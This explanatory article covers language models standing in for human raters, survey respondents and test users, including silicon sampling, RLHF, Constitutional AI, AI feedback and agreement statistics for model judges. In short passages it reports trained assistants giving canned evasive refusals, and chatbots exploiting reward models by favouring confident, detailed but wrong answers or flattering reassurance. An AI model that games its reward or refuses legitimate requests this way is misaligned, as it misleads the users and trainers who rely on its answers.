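# Simulated Humans in Place of Human Raters, Survey Respondents and Test Users

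## What does it mean to replace a person's judgment with a simulated one?

Much research and engineering depends on asking people what they think. Companies that build chatbots pay people to say which of two replies is better. Pollsters question samples of the public, psychologists run experiments on volunteers, and designers watch strangers try a new product. Language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, now stand in for people in versions of all four tasks. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) dates the spread of the survey version, which researchers often call silicon sampling, to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

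### Four jobs

A rater judges the output of an AI system. For example, a company training a chat assistant might show a contractor two replies to a question about getting a wine stain out of a wool coat, and the contractor marks the better one. That mark is called a preference label. The company uses many such labels to train a reward model, which predicts how good a reply is and guides the assistant's training. To replace the contractor, the company gives a language model the question and both replies and asks which is better. A model in this role is called a model judge, and the labels it produces for training are called AI feedback.

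Survey respondents report their own views. A model that answers survey questions as a described person is a synthetic respondent, and it is a digital twin when it stands for one real individual and draws on that person's earlier answers or interview. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, regularly surveys a panel of randomly selected adults, and in 2026 it created AI doubles of thousands of them. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that the model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, answered one question at a time, and that each answer was added to the prompt so that later answers could take it into account. If a panel member took the survey in Spanish, so did the double.

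Experiment participants also answer questions, but the researcher cares about the difference between people who received a treatment and people who did not. One climate-psychology experiment tested 11 interventions, including a message about scientific consensus, on 59,508 people in 62 countries, and measured their belief in climate change, support for climate policy and willingness to act. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models predict these people's responses from their profiles, as if the results were not yet known.

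A test user tries out a product, such as a checkout page or a chatbot, while its makers note where he or she hesitates or gives up. A simulated user is a model that clicks through the page or types to the chatbot in the person's place. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) uses simulated users in place of people in Rel-A.I., a test that measures how much people rely on a language model.

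### What the model does

The process is the same in all four cases, and it doesn't require the model to hold an opinion on the subject. The model receives a text called the prompt and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and repeats the step. A judge's prompt ends with a request for a verdict, so the likely continuations are "A" and "B". If A gets a probability of 0.7, the software can record A, draw at random so that A comes up seven times in ten, or keep the 0.7 as a score.

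A persona prompt adds a description of the person the model should answer as. One in Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, for a study of eating habits, begins "You are participating in a dietary recall survey", leaves a slot for a demographic profile and asks for everything eaten in the past 24 hours. The profile can be as short as "female, in her thirties", the example in Kumagae and Kaneko's *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026). Pew's profiles were much fuller. They included county of residence, religious attendance, past votes and 71 variables from an earlier survey of political values, and a second model wrote a short "expert reflection" on each person.

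Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, break the procedure into layers. With no profile at all, the model has a default distribution of answers y to a question s, which they write P(y | s). A profile x turns this into P(y | s, x). To simulate a population of N people, the researcher averages over their profiles:

P(y) = (1/N) × [P(y | s, x₁) + … + P(y | s, x_N)]

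An error can enter at any of these points. The default may lean one way, the profile may shift it too much or too little, and the N profiles may describe the wrong people. A researcher can also skip the individuals and ask the model directly what share of the public would say yes. Pew decided against this because separate estimates for different groups may not add up to the total, while individual answers always do.

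Even a full profile does not determine a person's answer. Suchecki and Florès divide a real person's answer into two parts, which can be written y = f(x) + e, where f(x) is the answer to expect from people with profile x and e is whatever belongs to this person alone. Gligorić gives an example from a US dietary survey, in which non-Hispanic white women aged 66 to 70 who weigh 60 to 70 kilograms and follow no special diet eat very differently from one another. A simulation that returns f(x) predicts the same diet for all of them, while one that draws at random from their real range of diets reproduces the variety but gets most of the individual women wrong.

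### Why the substitute is attractive

Gligorić estimates that a four-week survey of people costs $20,000. Pew recruits its panel by post from a list of US home addresses, and members receive an average of $11 per survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling. At that average, payments alone came to about $57,000 for the 5,166 people who answered its survey of late August 2026.

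Survey respondents are also harder to reach than they used to be. Pew interviewed 36% of the households in its telephone samples in 1997, 25% in 2000 and 9% in 2012, according to a summary on the trade site MarketingCharts (2012). The rate stayed near 9% for several years, then fell to 7% in 2017 and 6% in 2018 (Pew Research Center, *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline*, 2019). Response rates for standing panels can be misleading. In that August 2026 Pew survey, 92% of the sampled panel members took part, but the cumulative rate is 3% after counting the people who never joined the panel and those who dropped out (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Government surveys have much higher response rates, but these are falling too. The Current Population Survey, which produces the US unemployment rate, had a response rate of 64% in November 2025, the lowest in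 recent history according to Brookings.

A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that response rates are poorly related to nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from people who don't. Low response rates more certainly make surveys expensive, and the University of Michigan's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026) links researchers' interest in synthetic respondents to both fewer answers and more expensive polls. Some researchers hope for more than savings. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists proposals to simulate elites and small minorities, to run questionnaires too long for people to sit through, and to simulate interviews with people of the past.

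Simulation also costs money. Pew ran its doubles for only 6,700 of the 8,512 people who took one of its surveys because of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.6. Doubles of this kind also don't make up for nonresponse, since they are copies of the people who did respond.

### Three things a simulation can get right

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a company that sells synthetic research, gives the example of a hypothetical survey about expanding a data centre. It points out that a simulation could get the level of support right without showing who supports the expansion or what would change their minds.

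Suppose 60 of 100 residents answer yes and 40 answer no. A simulation with a double for each resident also produces 60 yeses and 40 noes, so it matches the distribution of the population's answers exactly. The number of individual residents it gets right depends on k, the number who say yes and whose doubles also say yes. The other 60 − k residents who say yes have doubles that say no. Since 40 doubles say no in total, 40 − (60 − k) = k − 20 of them belong to residents who also say no. The simulation therefore gets k + (k − 20) = 2k − 20 residents right. The overlap k can't exceed 60, and it can't fall below 20 because only 40 doubles say no, so the simulation could be right about as few as 20 residents or as many as all 100.

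| How doubles and residents line up | Both say yes | Both say no | Individual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 60 | 40 | 100% |
| At random | 36 | 16 | 52% |
| As badly as possible | 20 | 0 | 20% |

In the middle row, the doubles are randomly reassigned among the people, so 60% of the 60 supporters get a yes (36) and 40% of the 40 opponents get a no (16). The total is 60% yes in every row, so you can't distinguish the rows by the total alone.

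A simulation can also match more individuals while getting the overall result wrong. If all 100 doubles say yes, they match 60 residents, compared with 52 for the shuffled version, but the simulation shows unanimous support in a town where 40 people object.

Now the developer promises to pay for new power lines. In a second, comparable group of 100 residents who hear the promise, 70 say yes, compared with 60 in the first group, so the promise raised support by 10 points. A simulation that is off by only 5 points in each group can still badly misjudge this change. If it produces 65 and 65, the promise appears to have no effect. If it produces 55 and 75, the effect appears to be 20 points, double the real one. A simulation that produces 40 and 50 is 20 points too low in both groups but gets the effect exactly right. Li and Ji use "statistical realism" for the resemblance between simulated and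 real responses, and they treat the contrast between conditions as a separate target that needs its own check.

The shuffling problem also arises, in another form, when there is more than one question. If 60 of 100 residents support the data centre and 60 support a new bypass, the number who support both could be anything from 20 to 60. A simulation can match both totals and still give its simulated residents combinations of views that hardly anyone in the town holds. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compare respondents' complete lists of answers instead of comparing one question at a time.

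What a simulation needs to get right depends on the job. A newspaper predicting a referendum needs the overall distribution of votes, not each person's vote. A company training an assistant needs the right label on each pair of replies, and a health ministry choosing between two leaflets needs to know their effects. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) gives the corresponding rule that validation should match the quantity the study intends to estimate.

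### Floors and ceilings

A bare agreement score is hard to read. In the data-centre example 52% is what shuffling achieves, so a simulation with 55% has learned next to nothing about the residents. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement to expect by chance, p_e, from the agreement observed, p_o, and rescales:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

With p_e at 0.52, an agreement of 76% gives a kappa of 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5, half of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Chance agreement depends on the question. If 90 of 100 residents say yes and so do 90 doubles, random matching already gives 82%, and an agreement of 85% yields a kappa of only about 0.17. For a rater choosing between two replies that win equally often, chance agreement is 50%. Giving everybody the most common answer is a tougher baseline than chance, and it scores 60% in the original example. For whole respondents,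 Kumagae and Kaneko use a generator that draws each answer independently, based on the share of real people who gave it. The generator needs human data, so it is more a reference point than a competitor. But it doesn't model a person at all, so a language model that does worse has little to offer as a source of realistic respondents.

At the other end, a simulation can't be expected to score 100%, because people don't fully agree with each other or with themselves. The level they do reach is the human ceiling. For raters, it is how often two people pick the same reply. For a digital twin, it is how consistently people repeat their own answers. Hullman and colleagues describe the common procedure, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions two weeks apart and divide the twin's accuracy by that consistency. If residents repeat their earlier answer 80% of the time and the simulation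 matches 64% of answers, the normalised score is 64/80, or 80%.

That figure makes the simulation look better than it is, because a version that says yes for everybody would score 60/80, or 75%. The simulation itself covers (64 − 52) / (80 − 52), or about 43%, of the distance from the chance floor to the ceiling. Readers should compare any normalised accuracy with what a trivial guess would score on the same scale.

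A simulation can also exceed the ceiling set by people's agreement with themselves. Suppose a resident would say yes on eight days out of ten. Her answers on two randomly chosen days agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always says yes for her is right 80% of the time. That simulation predicts her usual answer but doesn't reproduce her variation from day to day, which is why Chidichimo and colleagues count repeat agreement above the human level as a fault. For distributions of answers, the natural ceiling is how closely a second sample of people would match the first. Pew gives its August 2026 survey a margin of error of 1.6 points either way, so two such surveys in the same week could easily differ by a point or two by chance, and it would be unfair to expect a simulation to come closer.

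### Prediction and ground truth

People make two claims for simulated answers, and the claims need different support. The more modest claim is that a simulation predicts what people would say, which researchers can test by comparing its answers with human ones. The human answers then serve as the ground truth, the standard for checking the simulated ones. But human answers are imperfect too. Suchecki and Florès note that what somebody says on one day is a single noisy observation of an attitude.

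The bolder claim is that simulated answers can serve as ground truth, so nobody needs to ask people. Companies act on this claim when they train a reward model only on a model judge's labels or publish a poll of synthetic respondents as public opinion. Some would reject the claim even if the simulation predicted perfectly, because they think a person's answer is sometimes the thing being measured. The more ordinary problem is generalizing from one setting to another. Hullman and colleagues describe a common pattern in which researchers show that model and human answers agree in one setting, then treat them as interchangeable in a related setting where they have no human answers. No statistical guarantee covers that step. For research meant to confirm a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues propose keeping some people in the study, using their answers to estimate the simulation's error, and correcting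 for it. This keeps human answers as the ground truth, so the simulation only has to be a useful predictor.

Suppose the doubles' answers about the data centre closely match the residents' in March, and in April a local paper reports that the site will draw on the town's reservoir. The doubles will keep producing answers even though their profiles contain nothing about the reservoir. The only way to find out whether their answers still match is to ask some residents.

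## Can AI feedback train a model as well as human feedback does?

A company that trains a chatbot on a model judge's labels treats simulated answers as ground truth. To find out whether this makes the chatbot worse, researchers can train two copies, one on human labels and one on AI labels, and ask people which gives better answers. Google researchers did this with PaLM 2, a family of language models from 2023, and their raters liked both copies about equally. When a team at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, trained a chatbot on AI labels, people preferred its new answers to its old ones but found fewer of the new ones acceptable.

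### From a preference label to a trained model

Both teams adapted a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its best-known description is Ouyang, Wu and colleagues' *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. They wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to imitate those answers. This first dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.

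The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Comparisons also capture qualities such as tone, for which no single answer is correct. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on them.

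A reward model gives each answer a score, r, but the labels contain only winners and losers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average penalty, −log P(winner beats loser). Suppose the reward model gives two answers about a wine stain scores of 1.2 and 0.2. If the rater picked the first, the penalty is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she picked the second, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the scores towards her choice.

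The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the result. A reward model can learn from labels like these which of two answers people prefer, but not whether either answer is good enough.

In the last step, the chatbot answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels. If the algorithm pursued the score alone, the chatbot could drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The quantity to maximise therefore includes a penalty:

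average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the chatbot in training and π_ref is the chatbot before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their probabilities for different answers differ, and τ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

The reward model already stands in for people in this procedure, scoring answers that nobody reads. AI feedback also replaces the people who provide the preference labels one step earlier. The rest of the training stays the same, but the chatbot learns someone else's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly OpenAI's contractors and researchers, and not human values in general. With AI feedback, the chatbot learns the preferences of one model and whoever wrote its prompt.

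### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's researchers were the first to try training a model with AI feedback, in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They wanted an assistant that turns down harmful requests and explains why. Their earlier assistant, trained on human labels, often gave canned refusals, partly because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. The new method replaces human labels about harm with a model that applies 16 written principles, the "constitution".

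The method starts with an assistant trained on human labels only to be helpful. The researchers give it a prompt meant to draw out bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. They then instruct the same model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite it. The rewritten answer advises against the hack because it invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. After four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each prompt, they train a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

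This new model then writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the one "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it gives the two answers become the label, and these soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers had to limit them to between 40% and 60% to stop the assistant from learning extreme answers.

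People still supplied about 43% of the reward model's labels. It learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons about harm. People also wrote the principles, the sample judgments in the feedback model's prompt and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, while a model wrote the other 140,335. Crowdworkers judged the finished assistants by talking to them and choosing between their replies.

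These crowdworkers found the assistants trained on AI labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than the ones trained on human labels. But the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. The human labels in the training data were collected earlier, without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that they led the reward model to score evasive answers higher. Some of the gap may therefore come from the change in instructions rather than the change in labeller.

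Too much training on the AI labels also made the assistant respond too harshly to harmful prompts, or reassure almost everyone who sent one that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The reward model evidently scored such phrases too highly.

Written principles are easier to review than labels, because people can read 16 sentences but can't read tens of thousands of labels and summarise what they teach. A company that wants to change a rule can also rewrite the sentence and generate new labels without going back to the crowdworkers. The choice of sentences is therefore important. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs in an ad hoc way, and they recommend that a larger set of stakeholders rewrite them.

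### Google's head-to-head test

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels and changed several things at once, so it didn't settle whether AI labels can replace human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the label source in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. (The initials stand for reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback.) They trained chatbots to summarise Reddit posts, to be helpful in conversation, and to be harmless in conversation. For each task, they took pairs of answers that people had already labelled, had a model label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels.

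The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, and the chatbots were much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small models. The labeller's prompt described the task and showed the two answers, numbered 1 and 2. The best prompts for summaries and helpfulness also asked for an explanation before the choice. As in Constitutional AI, the labels were probabilities. Because a model's choice can depend on which answer comes first, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the labeller gave an answer a probability of 0.8 when it came first and 0.6 when it came second, the label was 0.7.

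Three people then ranked each set of the finished chatbots' answers, without ties. The baseline in the table is the same chatbot before reinforcement learning. The "equal length" columns show the researchers' estimates of the win rates if both answers had been the same length.

| Win rate with human raters | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
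|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the unadjusted columns is statistically significant. On summaries, length explains more than half of the lead over the baseline. Both kinds of training lengthened the summaries from an average of 132 characters to more than 160, and raters tend to like longer ones. Adjusting for length hardly changes how the two kinds of feedback compare, since both lengthened the summaries by about the same amount.

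For harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% for the baseline, and here the lead of AI feedback is statistically significant. However, the human labels came from the same crowdworker collection that Anthropic had used as its comparison in Constitutional AI. AI feedback therefore beat the same human labels on harmlessness both times, and a better set of human labels might do better.

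The labeller often disagreed with the human raters. With its best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. For summaries, Lee and colleagues compare this with an earlier estimate that people agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The comparison favours the labeller, because they tested it only on summary pairs for which the human rater had been very confident, and those are probably easier. They trained the reward models on the full sets of pairs, without this filter.

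An AI labeller that contradicts people on about three pairs in ten can still train a chatbot as well as they do, possibly because many of its errors are random. If 90% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and a labeller flips one label in four by chance, A wins 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the labels. The reward model learns a smaller gap than it should, but with enough labels it can still rank A above B. More labels don't correct errors that always lean the same way, because the reward model learns them as if they were preferences.

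In a side experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers repeated the summary task with the Extra-Small model as labeller, which agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. The resulting chatbot still beat the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large labeller. Another side experiment suggests that agreement with people is only a rough guide to usefulness. Of two reward models trained on AI labels for summaries, the one that better predicted held-out human labels (77.9% against 74.2%) produced the worse chatbot.

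The researchers also estimated that each AI label cost 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices, less than a tenth of the price of human annotation. A chatbot trained on both AI and human labels did no better than one trained on human labels alone, beating the baseline 71% of the time against 74% in the same test.

The study is now old and covers only one family of models and three tasks, in which raters compared short texts mostly by reading them. The researchers dropped a fourth dataset because neither kind of feedback improved on the baseline once they corrected for length. A model also helped choose the final version of each chatbot by comparing candidates with the baseline. Lee and colleagues want trained human experts to remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. Because the results were based on people's rankings, they wouldn't show a fault that raters overlooked.

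### Scoring answers directly

The reward model is optional. Lee and colleagues also tested a version in which a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with the rating used as the reward. The prompt for summaries describes 1 as awful and 10 as perfect. A longer prompt with separate criteria would make this what is known as a rubric grader.

The software doesn't simply take the most likely rating. It reads off the probability of each of the ten numbers, rescales these so that they add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

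s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Another answer could also have 7 as its most likely rating but score 6.8, so the average can distinguish answers that would tie if only the most likely rating were used. The software then rescales the score to a range of −1 to 1, which turns 7.1 into about 0.36.

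Ordinary reward models learn from answers that the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. As training changes the chatbot, its new answers look less and less like those early ones, so the reward model's scores can become less reliable. Direct scoring avoids this problem because it uses a language model that scores from a prompt and never learned from the early answers.

When the Extra-Small model scored responses directly, raters preferred the trained chatbot to the baseline 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpful dialogue. For summaries, they also preferred it 60% of the time to a chatbot trained through a reward model on the same small model's labels. For helpful dialogue, the scorer was the same model as the chatbot at the start of training. That training used no preference labels from people or machines, and only a short prompt described what people want. Lee and colleagues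 didn't compare direct scoring head to head with human feedback, but its 74% for summaries is close to the 73% that human feedback reached against the same baseline.

### When the labeller's errors are not random

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent used a wider mix of prompts in *HRLAIF*. They had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) label answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, including maths problems, multiple-choice questions and open questions. Like Google's team, they ran each pair of answers in both orders and had the labeller reason before choosing. People then checked 500 pairs from each main category. The table leaves out ties, so guessing would score 50%.

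| Type of prompt | ChatGPT's labels alone | With a check against the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | 78% (no check) |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries | 57% | 57% (no check) |
| Maths | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |

On open questions, the labeller did about as well as Google's labeller did on summaries. On multiple-choice questions, it did no better than chance. Li and colleagues found that it tended to score more detailed and better presented answers higher, even when they were wrong. This error always favours the same kind of answer, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it.

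The effect showed up after reinforcement learning. Raters compared the chatbot's answers from before and after this training, and marked an answer satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and helpful. The new chatbot won 58% of the comparisons, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. When one user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the old chatbot supplied it, and the new one added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

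Both results can be true because a preference label is relative. When both answers are correct, the more detailed one wins, and a chatbot can win many such comparisons while making more mistakes elsewhere. The reward model learns only the differences between answers, so it can't detect the increase in mistakes.

The human test used only 240 prompts, and the number of satisfactory answers fell from 151 to 140, which could partly be luck. The chatbot's average score on four standard tests of knowledge, coding and maths also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4, which makes a real decline more likely. The study had no version trained on human labels, so it doesn't show whether human raters would have avoided the problem, since they can also be fooled by confident, detailed wrong answers.

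To fix this, the researchers stopped relying on the labeller's opinion where a correct answer exists. For maths and multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT first checked each answer's final result against the known solution and ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. It then ranked only the correct answers by the quality of their reasoning. The chatbot trained on these labels won 57% of comparisons with the original, and 156 of its 240 answers (65.0%) were satisfactory. The gain of five answers over the original is too small to rely on, but the average on the standard tests also held steady at 47.3. Labelling nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.35 with the extra step, up from ¥0.32, while human annotators cost ¥6.3 for a single pair. The known solutions are also a form of human input, since they come from published datasets or from people the company pays to write them.

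*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge that works only from a prompt with reward models trained on labels. All of them started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. On general assistant questions, the prompted judge matched the label 68% of the time when it reasoned first and 52% when it answered at once, while the reward models reached 73% to 74%. The gap was much larger on maths, code and logic, where the judge scored 69% and the reward models about 94%. The labels for the general questions came from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose title describes it as "scaled AI feedback", although the paper presents the judge's lower scores as a failure to match human preferences. The result on those questions shows that a reward model can learn one AI labeller's habits better than a prompted judge can guess them.

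The ranking changed on unfamiliar material. The researchers tested the reward models trained on maths, code and logic on reasoning questions from a separate benchmark. The standard Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance, while the untrained judge got 77% right. The best performer combined the two approaches, so it still needed labels. Mahan and colleagues had the judge write out its reasoning for many pairs, then trained it to favour reasoning that led to the labelled answer. This judge scored 90% on the familiar kind of question and 87% on the unfamiliar one. In one example, a user asks for two species that live in the ocean. The untrained judge chose a reply that named three because it gave more detail, while the trained judge chose the reply that named two.

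### What companies still pay people for

Since then, some of the human work has moved from comparing answers to setting tasks. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, said in early 2026 that reinforcement learning was involved in more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Trainers build a simulated setting, such as a copy of a banking website, and a model repeatedly attempts a job in it. Liu and colleagues list AI feedback and training on verifiable rewards, in which a check of the result replaces a rater's opinion, as recent extensions of the standard method. Tencent's check against known solutions was a small step in this direction.

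For tasks with correct answers, the valuable human input is often expertise. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by the pseudonymous writer circe, describes a friend who did this work as a mathematics student. He would set a problem with a single final answer, find the first faulty line in the model's reasoning, correct it and let the model continue from there. A sound solution usually took up to three or four corrections. If the model solved the problem too easily, he earned nothing. The account is second-hand, but it shows how different this work is from choosing between two replies.

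Companies also still buy plain ratings. Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help improve its models, and that it has fired several for using AI to do the work. International Business Times' summary of that reporting, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, adds that some projects can involve more than 10,000 people. In one project, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies, including for whether they flatter the user too much. Reviewers who check other contractors' work may not use AI either. The rules also ban AI detectors as unreliable, so reviewers look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and suspiciously fast work.

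This ban makes sense even for a company that generates many AI labels itself, so it isn't evidence of how many OpenAI generates. A contractor who pastes two replies into a chatbot and copies its verdict is charging human rates for a label OpenAI could produce for a few cents. If OpenAI produced the label itself, it would also know which model and prompt were used. The damage is greater if the company uses contractors' labels to check its model judges, because it would then mistake agreement between models for agreement with people.

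Contractors can also spoil labels without using AI. One who had trained models for several companies told Cox's publication, 404 Media, that they sometimes chose replies at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose.

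## How often do model judges agree with human judges, and how much agreement is enough?

Before a company replaces its contractors with a model judge, it can have both label the same items and count how often they agree, but the count is hard to interpret. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label how pairs of words are related. It matched the most common human label only 38% of the time but passed their statistical test for replacing a human annotator. When it compared chatbot conversations, it matched the most common human label 68% of the time and failed the test.

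### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. As the data-centre example showed, it can be high just because one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check the same 100 chatbot answers. Each approves 80 and rejects 20, and their labels match on 80 of the 100.

| | Second rater approves | Second rater rejects | Total |
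|---|---|---|---|
| First rater approves | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First rater rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If they had handed out the same numbers of approvals and rejections at random, both would approve 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The table shows why kappa is so much lower than 80%. Of the 20 answers that the first rater rejects, the second rejects only 10. A company that pays raters to catch bad answers cares most about those 20.

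Researchers often describe kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The scale is only a convention, and it doesn't account for how hard the task is. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, four experts judged the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer youth, and their agreement with one another was only 0.53 on Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters. Rejecting a model judge for reaching only "moderate" agreement on that task would be unreasonable.

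### The claim from MT-Bench

The claim that model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other goes back to Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbots' conversations with a user. The paper made this claim about the best models of the time, judging general chat. If it is right, those models had little room to agree with people more often.

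However, this comparison is often misleading because researchers compare the model with the majority label of several people, but compare the people with each other in pairs. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Any two of them agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two people are wrong on the same question. A fourth person who is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, agrees with that majority about 74% of the time. This person seems to exceed the 68% agreement between people but is no more accurate than the other three.

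### Judge's Verdict

Han, Titericz and colleagues at Nvidia ran a much larger comparison in *Judge's Verdict* (2025). They tested 54 models as judges, 43 of them open models and 11 closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The judges scored 1,994 model-written answers to questions, many of which were about company documents, technical manuals and other texts. Each judge saw the question, the answer and a reference answer, and rated the match as none, partial or exact (0, 0.5 or 1). Each judge rated every answer with two prompts that presented the texts in different orders, and the researchers averaged the two scores. Three trained experts also scored every answer. The average kappa between two experts, which is the human ceiling, was 0.801.

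In the first step, the researchers calculated the correlation between each judge's scores and the experts' average score. A correlation close to 1 means that the judge gives higher scores to the answers that people score higher. They required at least 0.80, and 36 of the 54 judges reached it. But a judge that is always too strict can still have a high correlation. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do, which could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

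The second step therefore uses kappa. The researchers calculated each judge's average kappa with the three experts and compared it with the experts' kappas with each other:

z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Here μ_human is the average of the human kappas and σ_human is their standard deviation. A z of −1 means the judge's kappa is one standard deviation below the human average. The researchers classed 23 judges with z between −1 and 1 as "human-like" and 4 judges with z above 1 as "super-consistent". In total, 27 of the 54 judges passed both steps, with kappas from 0.753 to 0.813.

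On this task, the second step removed the nine judges with the lowest correlations among the 36, so a correlation cutoff of 0.825 would have passed the same 27 without kappa. The second step could still catch a judge that ranks answers well but scores them too strictly. Model size was a weak guide to which judges passed. A 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral passed with a kappa of 0.774, while Meta's much larger Llama 4 Maverick failed with 0.712. Very small models did worst, and one with a billion parameters had a kappa of 0.005, no better than chance. Han and colleagues credit the differences to training, but they compared existing models rather than varying the training.

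The number of judges that passed also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5 instead of 1, 18 judges would have passed, and with 1.96, the usual cutoff for statistical significance, 33 would have. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts, so the line between passing and failing is not very precise.

The four super-consistent judges agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (0.804 to 0.813, against 0.801). Han and colleagues suggest that these judges may be more reliable than a single expert, or that they may ignore subtleties over which experts reasonably disagree. The example of the three people shows how the first could happen, since someone who always gave the right answer would agree with each of them 80% of the time, while they agree with each other only 68% of the time. Agreement scores alone can't show which explanation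 is right.

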